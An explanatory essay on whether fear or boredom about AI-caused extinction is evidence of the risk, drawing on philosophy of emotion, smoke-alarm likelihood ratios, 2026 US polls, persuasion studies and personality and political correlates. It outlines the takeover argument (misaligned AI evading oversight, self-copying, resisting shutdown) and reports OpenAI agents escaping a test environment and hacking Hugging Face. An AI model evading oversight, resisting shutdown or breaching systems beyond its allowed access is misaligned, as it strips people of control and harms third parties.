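# Whether Feelings About AI Extinction Are a Guide to the Risk, and Why People's Feelings Differ

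## What would it mean for a feeling to be a guide to a risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have disagreed for years about whether AI could cause human extinction, and since September 2026 the question has had a mass audience. That month Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to the Axios news article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. People react to such claims with terror, unease, boredom, amusement or fascination, often after hearing the same reasons. Any of them may be tempted to treat their reaction as a sign of how large the danger is.

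Suppose two people read the same statement of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. One cannot sleep afterwards, and the other gets bored after a few pages. Both now know roughly what the argument is. Has either of them learned anything more about the risk from their reaction?

According to the argument they read, AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, including at AI research, and such systems might improve their successors faster than anyone could follow. Nobody yet knows how to give a system like that goals that reliably match what people want. The attempt to do so is called alignment. A system with the wrong goals could pursue them better by evading oversight, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and a capable enough one would succeed. People would then lose control permanently and might all die. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at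 OpenAI, wrote that without more robust alignment he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that most people could then die. The argument is about future systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot cause such a loss of control. A different worry, that people will use powerful AI to make weapons or wreck infrastructure, often goes by the same name.

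### Risk, credence and p(doom)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for dangers of this size, "existential risk". Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, however horrible, does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. The wording is awkward for AI, because a machine that killed everybody and carried on would be intelligent and come from Earth, so Earth-originating intelligence would arguably survive. For the AI debate it is simplest to read the term as a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term's boundaries are still unclear, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the possible definitions because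 it is "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to.

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and people's estimates vary widely. Axios lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The estimates also cover different outcomes and periods. Some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control that leaves people alive. Hubinger's figure covers a decade, but many others come with no date. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a further 30% chance of a permanent loss of control with survivors can honestly report a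 p(doom) of either 5% or 35%.

People can give a probability for a risk without having calculated it. Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", and he has offered an estimate himself. A gut response is the immediate feeling that a danger is or is not real, while a considered estimate is the probability a person reaches by weighing reasons explicitly. The two can differ in the same person. Someone might put the risk at 10% after an afternoon's thought and still save for retirement as though it were zero, or find the argument for the risk weak and still lie awake worrying about it.

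### Evidence, fit and use

Someone who asks whether a fear is a good guide might want to know whether it is evidence of danger, whether it fits the danger, or whether it is useful to have. People often confuse these questions and answer one as though they had answered another.

A feeling is evidence of a danger if people are more likely to have it when the danger is real than when it is not, which depends on what triggers the feeling. An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a swimmer who fears a shark beside her. Her fear is fitting because the shark is dangerous. If the shark is instead a realistic replica steered by harmless marine biologists, her fear is not fitting, but it is understandable, and philosophers call it warranted.

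When the shark is real, the swimmer's fear fits the danger but is not further evidence of it, because she has already seen the shark. If she took the fear as more proof, she would be double counting, which means treating a feeling as extra evidence when it only reflects reasons already weighed.

An emotion's usefulness is a separate matter, because it depends on what the emotion leads people to do. The encyclopedia's example is a customer who has lost his receipt, shouts at a blameless clerk and gets his refund. His anger is useful, but it does not fit the situation because nobody wronged him.

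Fear of flying shows how far the answers can diverge. Commercial flights worldwide killed one passenger per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, according to research that MIT News reported. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, or about one in 4.8 million flights. A passenger who is afraid on every flight would be afraid on millions of safe flights for each fatal one. His fear doesn't help him tell which flights are dangerous, so it is close to worthless as evidence.

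The encyclopedia calls fear of flying unfitting because accidents are so unlikely. The philosopher Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, uses a definition on which fear fits when harm to something valued has a "non-trivial" probability, above zero and below one. He adds that fear does not fit a harm that is as good as impossible. A risk of one in 13.7 million is above zero, so some fear of flying may be fitting by this definition. The natural way to reconcile the two views is to consider how strong the fear is, as philosophers usually do, as well as whether it is present. Slight unease at take-off may be in proportion to the risk even though a week of dread is not.

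Evidence on usefulness comes from the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when Americans flew less and drove more. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, reports that air travel, measured in passenger miles, was 20% lower in October 2001 than a year before. Driving on rural interstate highways, which had been growing by about 1% a year, rose by 5.2% over the three months after the attacks. Fatal crashes stayed above their five-year baseline for twelve months, then came back down when traffic did. Gigerenzer puts the extra road deaths at 1,595, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four planes. He stresses that this is an estimate, since a study without an experiment cannot rule out every other explanation. In a follow-up, *9/11, Act II*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) found that the rise in road deaths varied widely by region, and that regional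 differences in extra driving best explained this variation.

Such fear does not always kill people. When bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for about two months, but they did not switch to driving, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests that a weaker car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism may explain the difference. The harm from similar fears depended on what people did about them, so we can learn little about whether a danger is real from whether fear of it is useful.

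Fit is also limited as a guide, because judging whether a fear fits a danger requires knowing roughly how great the danger is. The sleepless reader therefore cannot work out the risk from AI by first establishing that the fear is fitting.

It is also unclear which kind of probability fear has to fit. Blatter imagines an investor whose phone dies just as a broker calls to say that the market has crashed. The investor panics, but the money is already either lost or safe, so there is no real chance left, only the investor's ignorance. If fear fits only real chances, this panic cannot fit, and the investor can know that. But if fear only has to fit the chances a person believes in, almost every fear fits. Blatter responds by starting from warrant, meaning what a person's evidence supports. AI extinction seems to be a mixed case. How hard it is to give a very capable system the right goals may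 already be a fact that nobody has discovered, like the state of the investor's account, while what governments and companies will do about it is still open. In both cases, it makes sense to compare a fear with the credence that the evidence supports.

### How likely and how bad

Suppose the sleepless reader puts the chance of extinction at 1%. She can be 99% confident that it will not happen and still be very frightened, because it would kill her children and everyone else. Strong fear need not reflect a belief that extinction is likely. A 1% chance is also large by some standards, at about 137,000 times an airline passenger's risk of death per boarding in the MIT figures.

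How much concern a risk deserves depends on how probable and how severe the harm is. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not counting the future generations that would never exist. People can dispute the multiplication, but if severity counts at all, the strength of a person's fear doesn't by itself show how probable they think extinction is.

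The same confusion appears in public debate. Axios compares a 10% p(doom) with Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Inside a lab, the article notes, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but people outside hear a safety alarm. Both groups may agree that disaster is unlikely, and the people outside can still be right that a one-in-ten risk to everybody's life is intolerable.

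Fear does not track severity closely either. Gigerenzer uses the term "dread risk" for an improbable event that kills many people at once, and observes that people avoid such events more than dangers that kill as many or more over a longer period. He contrasts dread risks with preventable medical errors, which by the estimate he cites killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Few people would avoid hospitals even after learning that. AI extinction, at least in its sudden versions, has the features of a dread risk. That might explain a good deal of people's terror without having any bearing on how likely extinction is.

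The bored reader's state is just as hard to interpret. He may think the chance is one in a million. He may think it is 10% and feel nothing because the event seems far off or he cannot picture it, or he may have disliked the prose.

### Smoke alarms and track records

Either reaction is evidence about the risk only if its probability depends on how large the risk is. A smoke alarm illustrates this, using invented numbers. Suppose it goes off on 90 of every 100 evenings when there is a fire in the house, and on 3 of every 100 evenings when there is none, usually because of toast. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 90 divided by 3, or 30, so the sound is good evidence of fire. If a second alarm goes off on 90 evenings in 100 whether or not there is a fire, its ratio is 1, and the sound is no evidence of fire, however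 loud it is.

An alarm's silence can be evidence too. The good alarm stays quiet on 10 of 100 evenings with a fire and on 97 of 100 without, a ratio of about one tenth, so its silence is decent evidence that the house is safe. An alarm with no battery is silent every evening, so its silence is not evidence either way. Likewise, dread or boredom about AI is evidence about the risk only if its likelihood depends on the size of the risk, however strongly or sincerely a person feels it.

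A claim can remain improbable even when there is good evidence for it. Suppose fires break out on one evening in 1,000. Over 100,000 evenings, a good alarm sounds for 90 of the 100 fires, but it also gives about 3,000 false alarms. When it sounds, the chance of a fire is therefore only about 3%, which is still high enough to justify getting out of bed.

All of this relied on counting evenings. For people who state probabilities, the corresponding check is calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. We can learn a lot about her calibration from a few hundred forecasts, but very little from one wet day.

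There are no past human extinctions to count. As Bostrom (2006) writes in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, "Since we are still here, we know that no existential disaster has ever occurred." He grants in a later paper, *Existential Risk*, that the probability of such risks is often difficult to assess. Our survival so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because any species able to look back on its past must have survived, whatever the odds were.

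Waiting will not settle much either, because extinction would leave nobody to check the forecasts, and survival would barely distinguish between most of them. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival 90% and the second 99%, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 0.91, which is little reason to trust one over the other. Survival would be strong evidence only against a forecaster who was nearly certain of extinction. It would count heavily against Yampolskiy's 99.99% if that figure had a date, but Axios reports it without one.

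Researchers can only test indirectly whether feelings are a guide to the risk, by scoring people's predictions, and even their hunches, on related questions that do get answers, such as when an AI system will pass a given test or how often a safeguard will fail. A good score would be some evidence, but its strength depends on whether judgement that works for events with precedents also works for one without any, and researchers cannot learn that from past cases.

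## How do people react to the claim that AI could end humanity?

The sleepless reader and the bored reader are two cases from a wide range. Among people who think the danger is real, one felt low for a couple of months when AI progressed faster than they had expected. Another sometimes cries when he has to think through what the future might look like. A third, who is naturally cheerful, compares his situation to crossing a very high glass bridge. Mostly he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but now and then he looks down and gets vertigo. Some people find it hard to make ordinary plans because they can't picture the world their children will grow up in. Others feel calm, tell themselves that humanity will win, or think about the problem without feeling much.

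These feelings often don't match what the same person believes. One parent thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of trillions of years of future value, but grieves mostly for one small boy. The same parent was badly shaken when a friend's spouse fell ill with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal, but would put the risk that humanity won't survive advanced AI higher than 1%.

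People who have only just heard the argument also react in different ways. An advocate who has put the case to many listeners reports that some freeze, some call it an interesting thought experiment and some joke that they never cared much about the world anyway. The advocate thinks an ordinary person freezes once the argument has sunk in. That is hard to check, because a listener who stays composed may not believe the argument, or may believe it and have a steady temperament, and people who fully accept the danger also joke about it.

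The same advocate suggests that people strengthen their feelings to match their belief by imagining hosting a party where a virus kills their friends one by one. Imagining this would upset almost anyone, however small the real risk from AI, so the fear it produces isn't evidence about that risk.

Most of these accounts come from people who already believe in the danger and chose to write about it. They show that the reactions exist, but we need surveys to learn how common any of them are.

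### The polls of September and October 2026

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

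Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults on September 24–27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

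ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults from October 9 to 13, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%).

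These polls worded their questions differently, so their numbers are not reliable evidence of a trend. In mid-September 37% of Americans chose one of Politico's top two answers, and in October 33% chose "high risk". The drop could easily come from the wording, since a person who thinks the risk is 10% might call it "significant" but not "high". Quinnipiac's 73% is larger partly because someone who thinks extinction is very improbable can still be somewhat concerned that AI could *potentially* threaten human survival.

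Extinction is also only one of people's fears about AI, and usually not the main one. When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Respondents had to pick one, so the other two-thirds may still worry about autonomous AI. In a poll that CBS News published on September 18, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), but harming people is a much broader category than killing everyone.

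Chapman University regularly surveys Americans about what they fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time in the latest survey, conducted in the spring of 2026. AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. So many Americans were already afraid of AI before the autumn, but their highest-ranked fears about it were about politics and money.

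### "Concerned", "likely" and "worried"

The Politico poll measured how large people thought the risk was, but some readers saw it under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). That majority combines everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. People can give that answer calmly, and presumably some of those who gave it were terrified and others were bored.

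When the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, 18% said "very" and 28% said "somewhat". The research organization Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents could have taken "concerned" to mean how probable extinction was, how bad it would be or how anxious they felt about it. Soon afterwards, in April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about probability and daily worry in separate questions, in an online survey of 2,444 American adults weighted to represent the population.

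An estimated 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, 21% worried a fair amount, and under 10% worried a lot or more. The survey question covered every kind of negative effect, so daily worry about extinction was probably rarer.

The time period also mattered. YouGov set no time limit, and 44% of its respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next 10 years, and 22% in the next 50. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. The 4% doesn't contradict the 22%, because someone can give AI a real chance of ending humanity and still think another cause more likely.

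Rethink Priorities also found that people's worry was more closely tied to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. The researchers suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may feel more able to do something about it. They also suggest that the question about overall harm might capture more kinds of worry. If the first explanation is right, surveys of worry about AI mostly measure people's ordinary fears.

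These figures are more than three years old and public opinion has since moved, but the gap between belief and urgency remained in the summer of 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. In that poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters polled, did not name AI as a top-two issue.

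The headline's "don't care" overstates what the data show. Voters who put the cost of living and health care first may also care about AI, and some may expect extinction to be centuries away or think no politician can prevent it. Many may not really hold the belief in the way the poll suggests, because people answer surveys quickly and face no consequences for saying "likely."

### What changes when people hear the argument

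The polls record what people think after years of films, headlines and conversations. To measure the effect of the argument itself, a researcher can ask people for their estimates before and after presenting it. Katja Grace and Nathan Young did this in 2024, and AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the results. They ran four small polls of the American public, with 500 people in the main one and about 570 in total. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate.

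In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, a small effect that could be mostly noise. If 175 people changed their estimates and each was equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would appear about 7% of the time.

How compelling participants found an argument was only loosely related to whether it changed their minds. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to producing music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it was among the three worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

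Small changes in presentation had large effects. When Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument in the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. People also gave substantially lower starting estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem respectable. Expert opinion was the worst argument for raising estimates. One reader of the results suggested that it may have pulled people down because it gave 5% as an example of the experts' credence, while the median participant had started at 11%. The same reader doubted that people's stated numbers were their true credences, since the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

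Grace calls the survey "small and scrappy" and says it was not carefully checked for errors. If Grace and Young divided participants evenly among the eleven arguments, each argument had fewer than 50 readers, so the ranking of the arguments is unreliable. Participants also read only a short text in the middle of a questionnaire, which is limited exposure to an argument.

A Harvard audience heard a much stronger case for the claim on March 11, 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at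 the end. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

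The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with the others. One natural explanation is that familiar listeners had already taken the arguments into account, so moving much on hearing them again would have been double counting. But newcomers may also be easier to sway, whether or not the arguments are good, because they don't know the replies. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. There are too few "experts" to settle it, since their downward shift comes from two people.

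Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of an upward tilt, compared with no tilt, among those who changed their answers. They chose the size of the tilt to fit the data, so the ratio somewhat overstates the case for it, but a split of 29 increases to 6 decreases is still very unlikely to be chance. This is strong evidence that estimates in that room went up, but not that they became more accurate, because nobody knows the right answer to compare them with.

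It is also unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. No comparison group heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. The lowest of the seven answer options covered everything under 5%, and Grace and Young's results suggest that offering more options for small probabilities would have produced lower answers. Each option also covered a wide range, so the six-point shift is approximate.

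The audience was unusual as well. They had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, and half of them put the risk at 40–60% or higher before it began. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%, though to a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book it discussed and the study. That doesn't invalidate the numbers, but another team should repeat the study with other speakers, including some who think the risk is small.

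Both studies measured what people believed before and after the argument, but not how they felt. A newcomer at Harvard whose estimate rose from 30% to 50% may have felt dread or may have felt fine. Researchers who want to know whether dread depends on the argument or on a person's temperament would have to ask about feelings and estimates together.

### The alarm of autumn 2026

The public then heard many more arguments and much more news about AI. After resigning from Anthropic in September, Jacob Coxon said of advanced AI, "It will be smart enough to kill us", according to CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the probability of something bad happening was very low if people built AI the right way and very high if they built it the wrong way.

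In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, Pointer (2026) lists this among several incidents in which AI companies' agents breached the websites of businesses, research institutions and government agencies. OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The poll in Pointer's headline, run by the Associated Press and the research center NORC on September 24–28, also found that 80% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the country to keep AI under human control.

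Jenny and Justin Matthews, married therapists who treat anxiety, told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about AI. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, the Silicon Valley therapist Candice Thompson says she has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her clinical career.

Such reports don't show that terror about extinction is widespread. Justin Matthews attributed much of the anxiety to uncertainty about jobs, and the students CBS News interviewed talked about privacy and society's reliance on AI. "Existential" also means something different in therapy than it does in discussions of extinction. A psychologist in the same article in The Week traces existential dread about AI to a sense of having lost control and meaning, which a person can feel without expecting anyone to die. And the therapists described their impressions of people who had sought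 their help, so we can't infer from their reports how common these fears are in the population.

We can't tell from the polls how much of the alarm came from the warnings and how much from the incidents, mainly because of when the polls took place. Public First conducted its interviews just as current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines with their warnings, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) points out, and by then the Hugging Face attack had been public for weeks. Quinnipiac's poll came later still. To measure the effect of Coxon's resignation, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after it, with no other big AI news in between.

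Concern about AI had also been growing for years. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing place in everyday life, up from 37% in 2021. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same as in March. People's views on extinction may have shifted even though their views on daily life barely changed, but a high level of concern in September is not by itself evidence that concern jumped that month.

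Even perfect timing would not fully separate the two causes, because each strengthened the other's effect. Coxon's warning was presumably easier to believe after an AI break-in, and the break-in looked more ominous once people inside the industry were talking about extinction. Researchers could best separate the effects with an experiment, telling some people about the resignation, some about the incidents, some about both and some about neither, and comparing their answers.

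Whether alarm is evidence of danger depends on what prompted it. AI agents are more likely to break out of tests if companies find them hard to control, so fear prompted by such incidents is at least indirectly connected to the risk. For fear prompted by a resignation, the connection depends on what the person who resigned knew and why the story spread. In the Politico poll, Americans were divided over whether such warnings are sincere. About half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

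## Why do people react so differently?

In September 2026, Americans heard much the same news about resignations and runaway AI agents, but some were frightened and others were unconcerned. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by temperament, politics, knowledge and beliefs. Most of their studies survey people only once, so they show who is more worried but rarely why.

### Temperament

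Anxious people may fear AI more because they fear most things more. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents online in June 2023. Most participants disagreed with the gloomiest statements about AI. Lonelier people and those who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions easily, had less favorable views of AI's large-scale impact. Agreeable people, socially confident people and people who enjoy using technology had more favorable views.

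*Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the direction of these associations but not their strength. Guingrich and Graziano measured personality with a ten-item questionnaire, with two items for each of five traits. Such short measures are noisy, which tends to make associations look weaker than they are.

The wording of the statements is a bigger problem. One of them was "I worry that AI will take over the world". Suppose an anxious person and a calm person both think the chance of this is 5%. The anxious person is more likely to agree with the statement because she worries more in general. The survey could therefore have found a link with neuroticism even if anxious people thought a takeover was no more likely than anyone else did.

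Other researchers have found similar links with neuroticism, though mostly in studies of AI in general. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* found that Saudi students who scored high on neuroticism had more negative attitudes. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* found that among Chinese medical students, each extra point of neuroticism went with 0.05 points more concern about data privacy and security (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09). Students with that concern don't necessarily worry about extinction.

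The results for extraversion are less consistent. It made no significant difference among the Saudi or the Chinese students. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* is closer to the subject of extinction because its questionnaire covered whether ChatGPT is a danger to humanity. More extraverted women were less likely to think so. The researchers note that this contradicts earlier work in which introverts had more positive attitudes to AI. When researchers test several traits against several attitudes, a few associations are likely to appear by chance, so the ones that keep reappearing deserve more trust.

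Few personality studies measure how probable people think a dangerous scenario is. In one that did, psychologists tested 325 people for the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Participants then rated the plausibility and probability of scenarios from Bostrom's work in which an AI deceives people. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, Dark Triad traits were associated with these ratings. Perhaps people judge what a clever machine would do partly by what they would do themselves. But this result comes from only some of the 325 participants, so researchers should repeat the study before building on it.

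All of these are correlations. AI fears probably don't make people neurotic, since personality changes slowly, but something else could cause both. For example, losing a job might make someone both lonely and resentful of AI.

### Politics and age

American liberals have become more worried since 2023 that AI might wipe out the human race, and temperament changes too slowly to explain the shift. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% for liberals, while for conservatives it was 44%.

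Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) describes a similar reversal on a broader question. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. In June 2026, the figures were 49% and 56%. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties hardly changed.

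If people had only been reacting to AI's growing abilities, we would expect concern to rise on both sides. The split suggests that many people take their cue from politicians and commentators they trust. The Blaze reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and President Trump rejected the idea. This was too late to explain Pew's June figures, so any political cues behind the shift must have started earlier.

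There are other possible causes. A liberal who distrusts the Trump administration might reasonably expect it to control AI poorly, and so think the danger is greater than she did in 2023. That would be a judgment about the risk, even though it follows party lines. Worry about jobs may also have made people more afraid of AI's other effects. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, according to Pew Research Center, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%.

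The groups' membership may have changed too. If some worried moderates started calling themselves liberals, concern among liberals would rise without anyone becoming more worried. Pollsters could check this by surveying the same people each year. They could also measure the effect of political cues by showing everyone the same warning about AI and telling a random half that Sanders agrees with it.

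The size of the split also depends on the question. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 17% of people on the right and the same share on the left thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The two sides differed mainly on the next answer down, a "significant" risk. On the right, 17% chose it, compared with 26% on the left. Adding those who saw a moderate risk brings the totals to 61% on the right and 72% on the left. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes this as little difference between the parties. The 11-point gap isn't trivial, but it is smaller than YouGov's.

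One reason may be that Politico's pollsters sorted people by their 2024 vote, which puts moderates in both groups, whereas YouGov compared liberals with conservatives. The parties are further apart on AI's risks in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious.

Age is harder to assess. The Blaze asked Politico how the answers varied by demographic group but had no reply by its deadline. Even if 25-year-olds clearly worried more than 70-year-olds, it might be because they have more years to lose, because AI threatens their careers, or because they grew up with different films and news. A single poll can't separate the effects of being young from those of belonging to a particular generation.

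### What people know

Experts disagree about the risk too, and some of them know much more than others about the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, of whom 111 responded. Among these experts, 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the argument for extinction risk.

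Experts who knew the idea better tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though many people who know the idea are unworried. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. If the experts were split into halves by familiarity, a correlation of this size would mean that about 57% of the more familiar half were more concerned than the typical expert, compared with about 43% of the less familiar half.

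Some differences were larger. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, only 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature and learn its vocabulary than people who find the whole idea silly. Similarly, people who can name all the cards in a tarot deck are presumably more likely than others to believe in tarot. On the other hand, epidemiologists presumably worried more than most people about pandemics before 2020 because they knew more about them. We can't tell from a correlation between knowledge and concern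 which of these cases AI resembles.

The correlation is also weak enough that a small group of respondents who know the terms well and are very concerned could have produced much of it. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field did the study. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

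Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether learning the arguments makes people worry. Each expert read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, another was a vivid near-future scenario, and a third was a magazine article on AI that avoided the subject of existential risk. The texts had no clearly detectable effect on experts' views. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is very different from years of study.

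The most concerned experts had gaps in their knowledge too. They knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did, so skeptics and concerned experts can each accuse the other side of not understanding the subject. The two sides also overlapped. Of the experts, 43% agreed that people overstate the risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

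Their answers did tend to fall into two patterns, which Field calls seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent. This might partly explain why some people find the argument funny. A warning about extinction may sound absurd to someone who thinks of AI as software, but is less likely to amuse someone who thinks of it as a new and cleverer species.

### What people disagree about

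Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to pinpoint where optimists' and pessimists' arguments diverge. They used AI language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each guest's case into premises and a conclusion and filled in unstated premises. This gave 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

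The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers settled a deeper one. The table gives the results, with examples from the comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy.

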